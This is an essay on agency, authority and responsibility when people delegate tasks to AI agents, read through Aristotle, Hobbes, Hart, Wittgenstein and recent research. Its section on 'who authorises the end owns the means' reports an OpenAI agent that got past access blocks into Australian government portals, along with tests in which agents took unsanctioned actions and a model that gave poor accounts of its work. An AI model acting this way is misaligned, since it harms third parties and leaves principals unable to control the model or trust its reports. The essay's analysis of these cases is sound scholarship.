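# Human agency and responsibility when tasks are delegated to AI agents: what philosophy and the humanities say

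## What it means to hand a task to an AI agent

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that receives a goal and a set of tools, then chooses its own steps towards the goal with little human direction. Someone might ask it to find the fault in a program, plan a trip or clear an inbox, and come back later to look at the result. Since ancient times, people have handed work to others and asked, when it went wrong, whose act it was and who had to answer for it. Philosophy, law and theology worked out their answers for servants, soldiers, employees and attorneys, who were all human beings and could give their reasons and take the blame. It is much less clear that an AI agent can do either in the sense that responsibility requires.

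Delegating a task to an AI agent involves four roles. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The developer builds the model or the system, the deployer puts it into operation, and the user gives it a task. One party can fill all four roles, as when a programmer builds an agent and runs it on her own email. A customer who types a complaint into a bank's service agent is only a user, because the agent acts for the bank.

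### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that on its own can only take in text and produce more text. Ordinary software around the model passes it the goal and a list of tools, which are other programs it can call on, such as a web search, a calendar, a mail account or a terminal for running code. The model produces a plan and a request to use one of the tools. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model works from, and the model uses that result to produce its next request. This repeats until the model returns a finished piece of work, stops to ask something, or reaches a limit that somebody set beforehand, such as a maximum number of rounds. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stresses that the agent has to check its progress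 at every step against what the tools return.

Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange an hour's meeting with three colleagues next week. The agent checks the calendars and finds no hour when everyone is free. The request doesn't say what to do in that case. The agent could move an existing appointment, propose half an hour, or leave out one colleague, and the person who asked may never learn that it made a decision.

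This is what separates an agent from a tool that a person operates. A spreadsheet adds up the column that the bookkeeper selected, and a drill turns while a finger presses the trigger. An assistant that only answers is different again: it produces a draft or a piece of advice and then waits, and if the draft goes out, a person sent it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe the change as one from systems that answer to systems that act. Automation of the older kind comes closer, because a mail filter also runs with nobody watching. But a person wrote the filter's rule, and the filter applies it to every message alike. An agent, as The Decoder explains, draws up the plan as well as carrying it out. (The borders are soft. A chatbot that searches the web before it replies is already running a small version of the loop.)

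Engineers use "agent" as a technical term for programs that pursue goals with tools. Philosophers use "agency" to mean the capacity to act, which they usually tie to intentions and to the mental states that cause an action. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) keep the two meanings apart in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, a review of 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents. They are right to, because calling a program an agent does not establish whether it has intentions.

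### How much the person still decides

A person who hands a task to an AI agent (the principal) remains involved in it. Baum and colleagues divide a single run of an agent into three phases. In the specification phase, the principal sets the task and its constraints. In the action phase, the agent plans and uses its tools. In the inspection phase, the principal reviews the result and adjusts the instructions for next time. Designs differ most in the action phase, ranging from agents that stop for permission at every step to agents that never do.

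Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) turn this difference into a scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate all five with one request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

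As an operator, the user plans and does the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. As a collaborator, she shares the work with the agent. It drafts a plan, which she edits, and she keeps the data analysis for herself and can take over any part of the agent's work at any time. As a consultant, she gives her preferences when the agent asks for them, while it plans and carries out the project. She can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to take over. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs her consent for a step, such as logging in to a database or settling the format of the final report. As an observer, she can only read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

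The model, the tools and the request stay the same at all five levels. Feng and colleagues use this to make their main point, that an agent's capability does not determine how closely a person directs it. Such scales are much older than language models. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea work, and the car industry has its levels of driving automation. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this history before adopting the five levels to sort a company's agents by risk.

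One weakness of a scale of designs is that people do not always play the part the design gives them. Feng and colleagues themselves worry about approvers who agree to everything. Someone who clicks "yes" to each request without reading it is, in practice, an observer.

Some of the best evidence of how people use agents in practice comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users switched this off entirely in about 20 percent of their sessions, and after some 750 sessions the share had passed 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns against 5 percent for beginners. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts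 until it stops.) Anthropic takes the two trends together to mean that people stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but as the company grants, experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction whoever is watching. And an uninterrupted turn looks the same in the data whether or not the user was following the work.

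These findings complicate the claim that autonomy is the developer's design decision. The same program needs one user's approval for every command but runs unchecked for another. Defaults also change. Anthropic (2026) has made working without step-by-step approval the default in another of its products, Claude Science, wherever that mode is available.

Another way to measure human direction is to count decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to list the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made roughly 70 percent of the planning decisions, about what to do and what would count as done, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. One instruction set off about ten actions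 on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The study covers only interactive sessions, where a person is at the keyboard. It leaves out a substantial amount of non-interactive use, in which people presumably make a smaller share of the decisions.

How an agent carries out a task also matters. Cheong and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a feature to a program and, in doing so, determines how long the feature keeps people's data, whether personal details end up in a log file, and whether a blind user's screen reader can read the new page. These technical choices are also partly ethical. A developer then approves the whole package, and quite possibly nobody has made any of those choices deliberately.

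The most recent measurement of how long agents work alone, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures tasks by how long they would take a person. In October, agents completed on their own 46 percent of the company's research tasks estimated at two to four hours of human work, up from 23 percent in March. These are OpenAI's own figures, and part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks its researchers delegate, a caveat that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays.

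How long an agent runs is a separate matter from the length of the job, since it may finish a three-hour job in far less than three hours. In Anthropic's February data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive at the advertising group Monks claims that its coding agents have worked unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours without making mistakes. The claim about mistakes deserves some doubt, but the duration is credible enough, because OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which the company's coding agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption.

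The volume of agent activity reduces supervision as much as the duration of each task does. In October, according to Infobae, each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, and two thirds of them had four or more agents running at once at peak times. With eight-hour working days, that is more than forty-five hours of activity every twenty-four hours, which is more than anyone could watch even without sleeping.

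### The secretary agent

Programming still dominates the data, but it is a poor case for thinking about responsibility, because a programmer can test code before it affects anyone, whereas a letter has reached its reader once it is sent. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) recounts how ordinary users began letting agents manage their calendars and read and write their files early in 2026. Baum and colleagues use this more everyday kind of delegation for their central example.

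Their principal leads a research group and deploys a personal AI agent to manage her professional correspondence. It sorts incoming messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests, and forwards whatever needs her attention. Her correspondents are collaborators, students, journalists and administrative staff, and she may have to keep from one what she can tell another. The agent runs continuously and handles dozens of items an hour. Checking thirty items an hour for two minutes each would leave her no time for research, and she deployed the agent to avoid that work.

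### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose one of those replies does some damage. It would be natural to say that the research leader is responsible, and just as natural to deny it. Both claims may be true, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship and everyone else aboard. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. He said the storm was responsible for the loss. Doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane, and the courts held him legally responsible for the loss.

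Causal responsibility means only having brought something about. A storm, a rusted bolt or an AI agent can be causally responsible for a harm. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. A ship's captain has these duties whether or not anything goes wrong. A blameworthy person deserves blame because they acted wrongly and have no excuse. A party that is legally liable for a harm must pay for it, repair it or be punished for it.

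Answerability means being open to a legitimate demand to explain and justify what happened. Hart did not list it separately but treated it as part of liability. Antony Duff separates the two in *Answering for Crime* (2007), arguing that a person can owe an account of what happened and then give one that clears him.

The drunken captain is responsible in every one of these ways, so the differences are easy to miss. Suppose instead that the captain was sober and careful, and that the ship sank in a storm because of a flaw in the hull that no inspection could have found. The flaw and the storm caused the loss. The captain had the same duties as before, and an inquiry may still summon him and expect a full account, but he deserves no blame. The company that owns the ship may have to pay anyway. People arguing about AI agents often confuse these kinds of responsibility, for instance by concluding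 that nobody has to answer for a loss because nobody is to blame for it. That does not follow, since the sober captain may have to answer for a loss even though he is not to blame.

### Control and knowledge

Blameworthiness is the hardest of these to establish. The classical account of its conditions is in Book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which says that people earn praise and blame for what they do voluntarily. An act is voluntary when it originates in the person who does it and that person knows the particular circumstances. Two kinds of excuse follow. The first is force, as when a wind carries someone off and he contributes nothing to the movement. The second is ignorance of the particulars. A person might not know who is acting, what he is doing, to whom or what he is doing it, with what instrument, for what end, or how gently or violently. In one of Aristotle's examples,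 a man sets off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. Philosophers today speak of a control condition and a knowledge condition, and most accounts of moral responsibility contain some version of both.

Neither excuse is unlimited. Sailors who throw the cargo overboard in a storm would rather have kept it, but they still choose to throw it, and Aristotle counts such acts as closer to the voluntary. Nor does ignorance excuse a person who brought it on himself. He mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender had it in his power not to get drunk. Hart's captain therefore gains nothing by pleading that when the ship struck he could neither steer nor see. His fault lies earlier in the evening, when he could do both. (Theories of meaningful human control over machines look for a similar link back to a person, under the name of tracing.)

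The research leader with her secretary agent fits neither picture. She was sober, and using an agent for one's mail is not reckless in itself. She controlled whether to deploy the agent, what to tell it and when to check its work, and she knew what the replies were for. But she left the agent to decide who received this particular reply, what it contained and how it was worded, all of which are on Aristotle's list. The agent, in turn, may not be the kind of thing that anyone can sensibly blame. Some philosophers conclude that cases like this open a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible although nobody meets the conditions. Whether they are right depends on what happens to the principal's control and knowledge when she decides only the goal, a question that neither Aristotle nor Hart had to face in this form.

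## Delegation: giving another the authority to decide

The research leader whose agent answers her mail has delegated her correspondence. When a person (the principal) delegates, she gives another (the delegate) a task and the authority to decide how to do it. A full delegation has four parts: a task, authority, discretion, and a duty to report back. The task defines what counts as success. Authority means that what the delegate does within the task counts as the principal's own act. Discretion covers the choices the principal leaves open. The delegate has a duty to report back because the principal still has a stake in the outcome and can take the task back.

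Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), takes this structure from organisations, where a manager lets a subordinate make some decisions, keeps supervising and can change the arrangement. Researchers on human-computer interaction sometimes define delegation more narrowly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to execute a task. But authority to execute a task need not include authority to decide. A person may want an agent to fill in her tax return and still insist on deciding what to claim. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much of the work an AI should carry out and who should have the final say on important decisions.

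### Instruments, advice and abandoned tasks

A delegate differs from an instrument in having discretion, as an AI agent differs from a drill or a spreadsheet. The difference is one of degree, since a modern washing machine weighs the load and sets its own running time. Nobody minds whether that comes to forty minutes or forty-five, whereas people do mind who receives a letter and what it tells them. (The sociologist Bruno Latour spoke of delegation even to a mechanical door-closer, a much wider use of the word that leaves discretion out.)

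Someone who asks for advice still makes the decision herself, whereas someone who delegates lets another person make it. A patient can ask a surgeon whether to have an operation and then decide for herself, but she delegates the decision about where to cut once she is under anaesthetic. Mateescu distinguishes between assistive and agentic AI systems in the same way. The distinction is less clear when someone follows every recommendation without reading it, like the approver who always clicks "yes", because she has asked only for advice but has in practice delegated the decision.

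Delegating a task differs from abandoning it because the person who delegates keeps the duties of their post, the power to step back in, and a way of finding out when they should. A ship's officer who hands the watch to a competent mate, with orders to wake him if visibility drops, has delegated it, while one who simply goes to bed and trusts that somebody will notice a problem has abandoned it. It is easy to drift from delegation into abandonment, since a person can do so just by no longer reading the reports.

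### What an AI agent can receive

An AI agent can be given a task. Whether it can be given authority is a harder question, because authority can mean two things. One is access, such as a password, a payment card or an email address, and software can have all of these. The other is the power to commit the principal. An AI agent can exercise this power too, but only in a limited sense, because it depends entirely on what the principal has arranged. For example, a shopkeeper who installs a vending machine has made an offer to anyone with a coin, and the machine needs no right of its own to complete the sale.

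Discretion comes in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) divide agency into seven capacities, including representing the environment, having goals, planning, learning and working without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner has several of these to a small degree, and agents built on language models have more. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, humans mostly set the final goals of these systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. This gives the systems discretion over means, and *Babysitting AI Agents* notes that vague instructions leave agents more discretion.

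The duty to report back is the one mark that an AI agent cannot have, even though most agents produce reports. A secretary who conceals a botched letter wrongs her employer, but an agent that leaves the botched letter out of its summary has a defect. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports that OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how the model communicated back to users about its work, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In the same article, Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig argues that overseers should rely on records the agent cannot alter rather than on its own account. Both treat reporting as something for engineers to build and check. Any duty here belongs to the people who build and deploy the agent.

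### Hobbes on authors and actors

Thomas Hobbes gave a classic account of acting by another's authority in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. He took his terms from the theatre. An actor speaks and acts in someone else's name, and the author is the person who owns those words and acts. Hobbes called the right to do an act authority, and compared it to an owner's right over goods. An author who has this right can license someone else to do the act for him.

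An agreement that an actor makes with the author's authority binds the author as if he had made it himself, though only "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further". Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing the extent of his authority does so at his own risk. If an actor only pretends to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone, "there being no author but himself".

Hobbes developed this account of authorisation for politics. Subjects who authorise a ruler without limit own everything he does, but if they set limits, they own only what they commissioned. He also applied the account to things that cannot speak for themselves. A rector can represent a church, a master a hospital, and an overseer a bridge. Churches, hospitals and bridges cannot be authors, so the overseer's authority has to come from whoever owns or governs the bridge. Guardians can represent children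 and people who have lost their reason, but those they represent cannot authorise anything while they lack the use of reason.

Like the bridge, an AI agent cannot be an author in this scheme, because it has no rights over acts and therefore none to lend. This matters when agents pass parts of a job to other agents, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, expect to become far more common. However long the chain grows, its authority has to come from a person or an organisation at the top. The agent does differ from the bridge in that it acts for someone else, the research leader, whereas the bridge has an overseer who acts for it.

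The secretary agent looks more like an actor in Hobbes's sense, since it writes in another's name. His account works well enough as long as the agent stays within its commission. If it agrees to a meeting on Tuesday, the research leader is committed. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, cite Hobbes in arguing that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own, because it exercises one that the principal already has.

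On Hobbes's account, there is a responsibility gap when the agent exceeds its commission. Suppose the agent promises a student a job that the research leader never meant to offer. She did not authorize the promise, so she is not its author. A human secretary who invented the offer would become its author, but the agent cannot. The promise therefore has no author, and under Hobbes's rule about peril the student bears the loss.

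One way out is to treat the agent as an instrument, not an actor. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes this view, describing so-called agentic AI as human agency that people delegate through computers. It holds that a system that breaks out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) has no more standing than one that stays inside. On this view, the promise to the student has an author again, but that author is the research leader, who never saw the letter and would not have sent it. This is hard to accept as a description of what she did, even if she ought to put it right.

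### What a human delegate brings along

Hobbes could assume that an actor would usually understand his commission. Human delegates bring much background knowledge to a task, and principals rarely notice how much they rely on it.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama bases an argument about AI risk on this point in an essay published in the online community Persuasion on 21 September 2026. As Nubiola quotes and summarises it in *Pensar la IA*, Fukuyama sees the main danger more in the growing use of ever more capable agents than in a future superintelligence. Every hierarchy, from a company to a national government, depends on delegation. A superior can control human delegates by giving them detailed rules, or can trust them to decide for themselves because of their training, skills and loyalty. Fukuyama thinks this is very difficult to get right among humans and will be harder still with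 AI agents. He also thinks people already delegate too much within their organisations, and he sees no reason to expect more restraint when the agent is much more capable.

Because a principal cannot foresee every case and write a rule for it, delegation depends mostly on trust in the delegate's discretion. That trust is reasonable only when the delegate has learned roughly what the principal has learned. Nubiola, a philosopher at the University of Navarra, gives the example of asking a family member to clear the dinner table and set out the breakfast things. The request mentions neither crumbs nor the dishwasher, but even a child who knows the household can manage it. Nubiola doubts that anyone could train a robot to do the same.

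People learn much of what training leaves out through conversation. A new secretary asks in the first week whether journalists should get the same answers as colleagues. He says that one letter sounds harsh and hears why it has to, and after a month or two he rarely needs to ask. In the three phases that Baum and colleagues distinguish, the principal of an AI agent sets the task beforehand, may have no exchange with the agent while it works, and corrects the instructions afterwards. The agent can ask questions, but answering each one uses some of the time that the principal hoped to save.

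Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw on studies of organisations and aviation to describe two related reasons why AI agents may fail to question instructions. A subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of orders he carries out without thinking them over. They argue that current AI systems have a wide zone because they comply with whatever does not set off their safety filters, so a small misunderstanding can pass unchallenged down a chain of agents. An "authority gradient" is a difference in rank or experience so steep that the junior person does not speak up. Language models' tendency to please may have the same effect. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to be able to stop when a request breaks no rule but is unclear in its context, and ask a human to confirm it.

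Fukuyama's contrast can be overstated. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and know a good deal about how people decline invitations or address a professor, so answering a letter may be a better test of them than clearing a table. Humans are also less dependably loyal than the contrast suggests. Economists have long studied delegates who pursue their own interests at the principal's expense. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present AI agents arguably have no such agenda, although badly specified goals can lead to similar results. An AI agent more clearly lacks local knowledge, such as which two colleagues are no longer speaking, and any stake in the outcome, such as a secretary has when he must face an employer he has embarrassed.

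### How much judgment to hand over

A principal who cannot count on shared background needs another way to decide what to delegate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* and an article by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff each offer a different one.

Tomašev and colleagues describe intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does what, which includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, setting clear roles and establishing trust. The appropriate amount of freedom and monitoring depends on the task, and two of the features they list bear directly on the secretary agent. The first is verifiability, since a principal needs little trust in a delegate whose work she can check easily, as with a formal proof. The second is reversibility. She can delete a draft, but she can't take back an email sent to someone outside. By this standard, an agent could be free to draft as it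 sees fit but have much less freedom to send.

In *From delegation to moral abdication* (2026), Mühlhoff examines how much judgment the user hands over to the language model in particular prompts and workflows, and how much "epistemic control" she keeps, which is roughly her command of the knowledge on which the decision rests. Suppose a teacher reads an essay, decides on a grade and has a model polish her comments. She has handed over almost no judgment. If she reads the essay and then asks the model to propose a grade, she has handed over some, but she is still in a position to disagree. If she uploads thirty unread essays and enters whatever grades come back, she could not defend any of them to a student who complained. This leads to what Mühlhoff calls moral abdication. His two case studies are automated grading and the termination of contracts in public administration. He argues that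 in both, the interface and the institutional setting can hide how much judgment people have given away.

The two frameworks conflict over responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues include its transfer in their definition of delegation. Mühlhoff holds that using a language model is defensible only if it is used as a tool, which means the human must still judge independently and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Mühlhoff seems right on this point. A transfer makes sense between humans because the delegate can take on a share of the responsibility, but an AI agent cannot, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves describe present agents as severely lacking in the capacity for moral decisions.

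But his standard would force the research leader to give up the agent, because she cannot form her own judgment on dozens of replies an hour. A director who leaves routine letters to a human secretary does not judge each letter either, and nobody accuses him of abdication. Mühlhoff could answer that the secretary has judged each letter and can defend it, whereas there may be nobody who can defend an AI agent's replies. That is a good answer, but it supports only the weaker requirement that some human be able to justify the policy under which the replies go out, including the decision not to read them. Meeting this requirement will usually be enough when the replies arrange meeting times, but it will not be enough when they end somebody's contract.

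People also lose the ability to judge if they never practise. The Decoder highlights a recommendation from the DeepMind researchers that systems should occasionally give humans tasks that an AI could do, so that they remain able to step in. Mateescu makes the preservation of such abilities one of his five conditions for legitimate delegation. (The others are that the user has authorised the delegation and can revoke it, that it has limits, that she can follow what the agent did, and that she can interrupt or refuse it.)

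### "Who authorises the end owns the means"

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on health care got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal, and three other government systems. According to Live Science, it had run into blocks while looking for information. The portal contains aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that hold individual claims. OpenAI took almost three months to notify the Australian government. On 24 September, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The case has led to a parliamentary inquiry.

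A tempting principle would settle whose act this was: who authorises the end owns the means. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The principal authorised the end.
2. The principal left the choice of means to the agent.
3. Whoever leaves the choice of means to another authorises the means that the other chooses.
4. Whoever authorises an act owns it.

It would follow that the principal owns the entry into the portal.

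The end is not in dispute, since the task was research and nothing in the available accounts suggests that anyone asked for a break-in. It is less clear whether the principal left the means open. In an example from Chai and Railton, a passenger in a driverless taxi names her destination and leaves the route to the car, but she has not left open whether it may drive across a park. Most constraints are unstated, like this one. Degioanni even says that much of what looks like an agent's autonomy is the agent filling in blanks that people left. Still, a principal does not waive a limit by failing to mention it.

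So the third premise fails as it stands. Someone who leaves the means open authorises only a choice among acceptable means, which is Hobbes's point about the limits of a commission. If a human researcher found the statistics office closed and climbed in through a window, he could not claim that his employer had authorised it by asking for the figures. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant restricts his better-known principle, that whoever wills the end also wills the means, to means that are indispensable and within the person's power, and breaking in is not indispensable to researching health spending.

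A defender of the principle can still appeal to risk, since whoever sends out an agent knows, or ought to know, that it may look for another way when it meets an obstacle. Live Science cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, some of them after faulty set-ups had made the intended goal difficult or impossible. Those findings came out in September, so they bear more on what a principal should expect now than on what OpenAI should have expected in June. And even a principal who took a reckless risk did not authorise the result, just as a farmer who leaves a gate open may have to answer for the trampled crops next door without having sent the cattle in. The law can hold one party liable for another's unauthorised acts, with examples ranging from the Roman law of slavery to the vicarious liability of employers,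 but none of these rules depends on the third premise.

The fourth premise holds even for wrongful acts. Hobbes says that when an actor is already bound to obey the author and does wrong at his command, the author, not the actor, breaks the law of nature. If someone had told the agent to get in by any means available, the entry would have been that person's act.

Judging the late notice does not require a theory of delegation. Only people at OpenAI could tell the Australian government about the entry. If they knew about it, their silence was their own omission. If they did not, they would have to explain why they took so long to find out what their agent had done.

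### Authority that the principal never had

An order to enter the portal would have made the entry the principal's own act, but only the Australian government could have made it permissible. The jurist Ulpian stated the general rule in Roman law that nobody can transfer to another more right than he has himself. To authorise an act can thus mean to make it one's own or to make it permissible. A principal can always make an act her own by authorising it, but she needs the relevant rights to make it permissible.

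The American case *Amazon v. Perplexity* raised the question of what rights a customer holds. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon inside a user's password-protected account at the user's request. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that before the launch Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

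On 9 March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had allowed. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes Judge Maxine Chesney's finding that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". In Ulpian's terms, the customers had tried to pass on more rights than they had, because they could enter their own accounts but could not admit anyone else.

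On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The court reasoned that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the help of Perplexity's tool, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, written by people who had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law. On that view the customer has not passed her right to anyone, so it makes no difference whether she could have. The court did not decide that customers may give access to whomever they like. In effect, the two courts disagreed about whether anyone other than the customer had accessed Amazon.

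Pattison and colleagues, writing in July, before the appeal ruling, reach a similar result with a less consistent argument. They first argue that AI agents differ from older bots because they negotiate, weigh options and exercise judgment. This is hard to reconcile with their later comparison of the agent to a browser, which the user is free to choose and a platform has no right to refuse. They also address the objection that a platform may forbid a customer to lend her account to a friend. They reply that the friend would get something he would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an AI agent gets nothing. That is true of the software, but less obviously so of the company behind it, which may gain data or business. Pattison and colleagues themselves say that an agent oversteps its authority if it collects training data for its developer during a user's errand.

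Their case is stronger where they ask agents to identify themselves as authorised and platforms to disclose whom they block. Hobbes would have agreed with the first request. On his account, someone who makes an agreement through an actor may demand to see the actor's authority, and the agreement does not bind if the actor does not show it.

The August ruling leaves most of this open. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that it was the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the computer fraud law. But the judges confined it to the facts before them, and Retail Insight Network reports that they set no broader principles for agentic AI. They sent the case back to the district court, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

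Its reasoning also does not carry over easily to the Medicare portal. Perplexity's users had told the assistant to shop on Amazon, but the person who asked for research on health spending had, as far as anyone has reported, said nothing about entering the portal. If the user of an agent is always the one who accesses a computer, then that person still entered the Australian government's systems on 18 June.

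## Instruction and intention: what was said and what was meant

Whoever asked the OpenAI agent to research health spending could fairly object that breaking into a government portal was never part of the request. People make the same objection about much smaller mishaps. The objection is odd because it treats an instruction as ruling out something that the person who gave it never considered.

### Dice and soupmeat

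Ludwig Wittgenstein describes such a protest in a note to section 70 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone asks him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. The objection is fair even if he had not.

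Wittgenstein rejects the idea that the speaker had a complete rule in mind, sorting all games into suitable and unsuitable ones, and said only part of it. People can use the word "game" without having drawn a boundary around it, just as someone in a city square can say "Stand roughly there" without marking a line on the ground. If another person later drew a sharp boundary, the speaker could not recognise it as the one he had meant, because he never had one in mind.

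Wittgenstein comes closer to a positive answer with his example of a pupil learning to continue number series. Told to keep adding two beyond 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and believes he is going on as before. The teacher insists that he already knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 should come after 1000. Wittgenstein does not doubt this, but he thinks it amounts to saying that the teacher would have answered "1002" if someone had asked him at the time. Likewise, in the dice example, the speaker would have said no at once if someone had asked beforehand whether gambling would do.

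Anyone can claim after the event that they would have said no, so the claim needs some check from outside. Wittgenstein's wider account supplies one, because he holds that orders get their content from training and custom. A listener who knows how adults talk about children and games should have seen that gambling was out, and he cannot defend himself by pointing out that nobody forbade it. (In a family of croupiers he might have a case.)

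The jurist Francis Lieber had reached a similar result more than a century earlier, while working out how judges should read laws. In his *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), a housekeeper gives a servant some money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber lists eight things she leaves unsaid. The servant should go now, or as soon as his other work allows. The money is for the meat, not a present. He should buy the cut the household uses for soup, get the best he can for a fair price, and go to the usual butcher or a convenient stall. He should bring back the change, add nothing disagreeable or harmful to the meat, and fetch it for the family, not for himself.

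Lieber argues that even if she had said all eight, she would not have excluded every misunderstanding, since each specification would need others to explain it. He mentions nursery tales about a man so anxious to speak clearly that he never manages to ask for food, and starves. Lieber concludes that a speaker has to trust to common sense and good faith at some point. Lawyers of his day had the same problem. In 1838 a boiler explosion on the Thames steamer *Victoria* killed a man named Andrew Brown. The coroner's jury described the accident in detail, down to the half bushel of burning coals, but the Court of Queen's Bench still found the description invalid because it did not properly state when the boiler exploded or when Brown died.

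If no order is complete, leaving something out is not in itself a fault. The housekeeper is not careless if she doesn't mention poison. She would be careless if she sent a new servant out on his first morning without telling him which butcher to use, because even an honest newcomer could not know that. She should tell each servant what she can't expect him to work out for himself. Likewise, doing as he was told excuses the servant only for gaps he had no way of filling.

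### Servants with nothing but the order

In stories about magical and artificial servants, the servants often follow orders without common sense. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, remarks that many such tales assume magic carries out orders literally. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), expected machines to cause the same kind of trouble. Petar Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, compares several artificial servants with present-day AI, examining what authority each one has, what can stop it, where it fails and who is then responsible.

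Talos is the oldest of them, a bronze giant whom Zeus gave to Europa to guard her on Crete. He circles the island three times a day and throws boulders at approaching ships. Nobody has told him who counts as an invader, and as Radanliev observes, he cannot tell a pirate from a trader, a refugee or an envoy. In Apollonius of Rhodes's *Argonautica*, the ship he drives off carries exhausted, thirsty sailors looking for a harbour. Nobody on Crete seems to have any means of calling him back. The sorceress Medea, a passenger on the ship, stops him, in Radanliev's version by pulling out the nail that closes his single vein. The poet blames nobody for the order, and if anything he pities the sailors and admires Medea's trick.

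The Golem's maker, by contrast, has planned how to stop it. In the best-known version, Rabbi Judah Loew of sixteenth-century Prague shapes a man from river clay to defend the ghetto. He brings it to life with a shem, a slip bearing a name of God, and takes the slip out every Friday evening so that the creature will rest on the Sabbath. The command to protect doesn't include when to rest, so the Golem rests only if the rabbi remembers to remove the slip. One Friday he forgets, and in some versions the Golem kills people before he can remove it. Radanliev reads the legend as placing responsibility squarely on the Golem's maker. He also cites an older story from the Talmud in which Rava creates a man and sends him to Rav Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. Because the man cannot answer, he also could not ask what an order meant.

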